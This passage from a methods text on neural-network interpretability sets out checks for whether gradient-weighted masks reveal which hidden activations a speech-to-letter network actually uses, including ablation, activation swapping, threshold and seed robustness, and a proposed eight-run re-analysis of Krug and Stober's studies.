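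The complement can also show the lost difference when the mask is uninformative. In the earlier layer of 1,000 neurons, ten had a weight of 1 and 990 had a weight of 0.01. The complement keeps 99% of the value of those 990 neurons, so it will resemble the unmasked profile regardless of whether the mask picks out the neurons the network uses. The complements of shuffled masks provide a fair comparison. If they show the lost difference just as clearly, the result is little evidence about which neurons the network uses.

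Even a clear result shows only that the difference lies in neurons with small gradients. Saturated or redundant neurons can have small gradients and still matter to the prediction.

### Remove or exchange activations

To find out whether the neurons that the mask nearly deletes matter, a researcher has to change their activations and run the rest of the network. The researcher replaces all these activations at once with their averages over the data set and measures how much the class scores change. Replacing them one at a time could miss redundant neurons. For comparison, the researcher also replaces an equal number of other activations that are equally far from their averages. If the mask is right, only this second replacement should change the scores much.

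Swapping activations between groups tests a specific difference more directly. Suppose the mask has merged the vowels of "cat" and "father". The researcher takes a snippet with the "cat" vowel and gives its low-weight neurons the values they have for the "father" vowel. If the network still outputs "a" with nearly the same scores, it encodes the difference between the vowels in those neurons but doesn't use it for this letter. If the scores change, those neurons do affect the prediction, despite their small gradients.

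A common objection to removal is that it creates internal states that did not occur in training, so the network's response may show little about how it normally works. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) studied this problem for text in *Robust Infidelity*. They replaced the most important words with a placeholder, one after another, until the classifier changed its answer. In one film review, hiding three words lowered the probability of a positive verdict from 99% to 72%. Hiding two more raised it to 95%, although almost nothing of the review was left.

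The language models BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate at finding toxic comments. But as words were hidden, RoBERTa's answer never changed for 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. The usual measure scores explanations higher when hiding a few words is enough to change the answer, and on it BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8.

Most of the comments were harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so a model may be right to keep the same answer. Hiding words also moved the two models' internal representations away from those of ordinary texts by different amounts. Crothers and colleagues advise against using such scores to compare models.

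That study masks words rather than hidden activations, so it supports the objection only by analogy, but it's still a good reason to compare removals within one network before comparing networks. Exchanging activations helps a little because every value then comes from a real recording, though the combination of values may still be new. A researcher can check this by measuring how far the later layers are from any state that real recordings produce.

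A network can keep the same output after part of its input is removed, yet process what remains differently. Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, searched directly for parts of an image that would keep the class score high when the rest was missing. The selected parts scored far better than those chosen by standard methods, but they looked like noise. They also disturbed the network's internal activations about six times as much as parts chosen by a search designed to preserve those activations. The network had apparently reached the same answer through different internal processing. Reports of a removal test should therefore include the change in later activations as well as the change in output.

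Retraining on the altered data, as in the earlier tests of input gradients, avoids unfamiliar states but does not test what the original network uses. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a version that removes only the highest-ranked pixels. For a hidden layer, the equivalent would be to train new upper layers on the low-weight activations alone. If these new layers can distinguish two vowels, the hidden layer encodes the difference, but the original network may not use it.

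### Vary thresholds, group sizes and training seeds

A result that depends on one arbitrary setting is weak evidence. The silhouette scores of the speech networks showed how much a cluster threshold can matter, and activation thresholds can have a similar effect. La Rosa and colleagues warn that a layer can seem impossible to interpret when researchers look only at its highest activations, even though its lower activations follow clear concepts. It's best to report the result for a range of thresholds, chosen before seeing which values favour the hypothesis.

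A group can also stand apart because it is small, since the random error of an average is ten times as large with 160 snippets as with 16,000. To test for this, a researcher can draw 160 snippets from every group, repeat the analysis many times and check whether a group such as the letter "j" still stands apart.

The training seed determines a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Suppose phonemes score 0.05 higher than letters in one network, but the gap ranges from −0.02 to 0.11 in five networks that differ only in their seeds. The first result is then weak evidence about the architecture or the task.

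If retraining takes too much compute, small random changes to the weights can serve as a test instead. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) multiplies all weights by random factors centred on 1. If the factors are close enough to 1 to leave the predictions almost unchanged, the clusters should hardly change either. But this tests only networks very similar to the original, so it can't replace retraining.

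### From results to verdicts

The table combines the checks. "Visible" means that a difference between groups shows up in the clusters or distances.

| Without a mask | With one shared mask | Other results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | Exchanging high-weight activations changes the output | Encoded and used |
| Not visible | Visible, but not with shuffled masks | Exchanging high-weight activations changes the output | Encoded and used, but hidden by larger differences |
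| Visible | Not visible, but visible with shuffled masks | The complement shows it, and exchanging low-weight activations leaves the output unchanged | Encoded but unused |
| Not visible | Not visible | It appears only with separate masks or different targets | Produced by the weighting |
| Visible | Not visible, and not visible with shuffled masks either | Exchanges give no clear result | Its disappearance is produced by the weighting; its use is undecided |
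| Either | Either | The result changes with the threshold, group size or seed, or an exchange contradicts the mask | Undecided |

"Real" and "artefact" here refer to differences in activations. A difference that appears only with separate masks may be a real difference in gradients, but it doesn't describe what the layer encodes.

An activation counts as unused only for the targets and inputs tested. One that doesn't affect the choice of "a" may matter for another letter, or for the same letter in a noisy recording.

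We can test the checks on data with a known answer. For example, a researcher could add a faint tone to half the recordings, chosen at random, before training a letter recogniser. The tone is unrelated to the letters, so using it would not help the network recognise them, though early layers will probably encode it. The checks should classify the difference between recordings with and without the tone as "encoded but unused". The pre-trained speech networks of 2021 provide a partly known answer of the opposite kind, because their fifth layer should represent phonemes well.

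### The missing speech experiment

Krug and Stober changed the mask, the threshold rule and the treatment of time between their 2018 and 2020 analyses. Testing every combination of the old and new settings takes eight runs. All eight use the same network and recordings, so the researchers would need to compute the activations and gradients only once.

The runs should use the same labels, Euclidean distance, complete linkage and the mask formula from Krug's thesis. They should cover only the hidden layers, because a mask reduces each letter profile in the output layer to a single number. The fixed threshold should be the distance used in 2018.

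Sorting destroys the match between activations and gradients, so runs that combine sorting with a mask must multiply before sorting.

The outcome to compare is the silhouette score of the phonemes minus that of the letters. The last four columns of the table show constructed values for this gap under four possible explanations:

| Run | Time | Mask | Threshold | Mask responsible | Alignment responsible | Percentiles responsible | Mask matters only after alignment |
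|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in 2018) | Sorted | No | Fixed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | Sorted | No | Percentiles | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | Sorted | Yes | Fixed | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Sorted | Yes | Percentiles | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | Aligned | No | Fixed | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | Aligned | No | Percentiles | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
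| 7 | Aligned | Yes | Fixed | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 8 (as in 2020) | Aligned | Yes | Percentiles | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Runs 1 and 8 give the same values under all four explanations, so the two published analyses can't show which one is correct. If there is time for only one new run, run 6 would be the best choice because it differs from the 2020 analysis only in the mask.

Real results may have several causes. If the gap were 0.10 in run 1, 0.14 in run 6 and 0.04 in run 8, the mask would have narrowed it by 0.10 and the other changes would have widened it by 0.04, leaving a net narrowing of 0.06 between the two studies.

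The first check is whether run 8 reproduces the 2020 cluster diagrams. If it doesn't, the original mask may have used signed gradients, which a second version of the masked runs could test. The researchers should also compare the cluster diagrams directly, since the remark about a smaller difference probably referred to them. To judge whether a change in the gap is larger than chance would produce, they could draw new samples from the recordings and repeat all eight runs on each sample.

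If the mask narrows the gap, the other checks can show why. If using separate masks for letters and phonemes caused the change, a single mask for both would return the gap to its unmasked size. Shuffled masks would narrow the gap just as much if uneven scaling were enough to cause the change.

If the explanation based on spelling is right, masking should reduce the distance between two phonemes that usually lead to the same letter, such as the vowels of "cat" and "father", by a larger proportion than the distance between two phonemes that lead to different letters. The low-weight activations that the mask removes should still separate the two vowels, and exchanging them between the vowels should not change the predicted letter "a".
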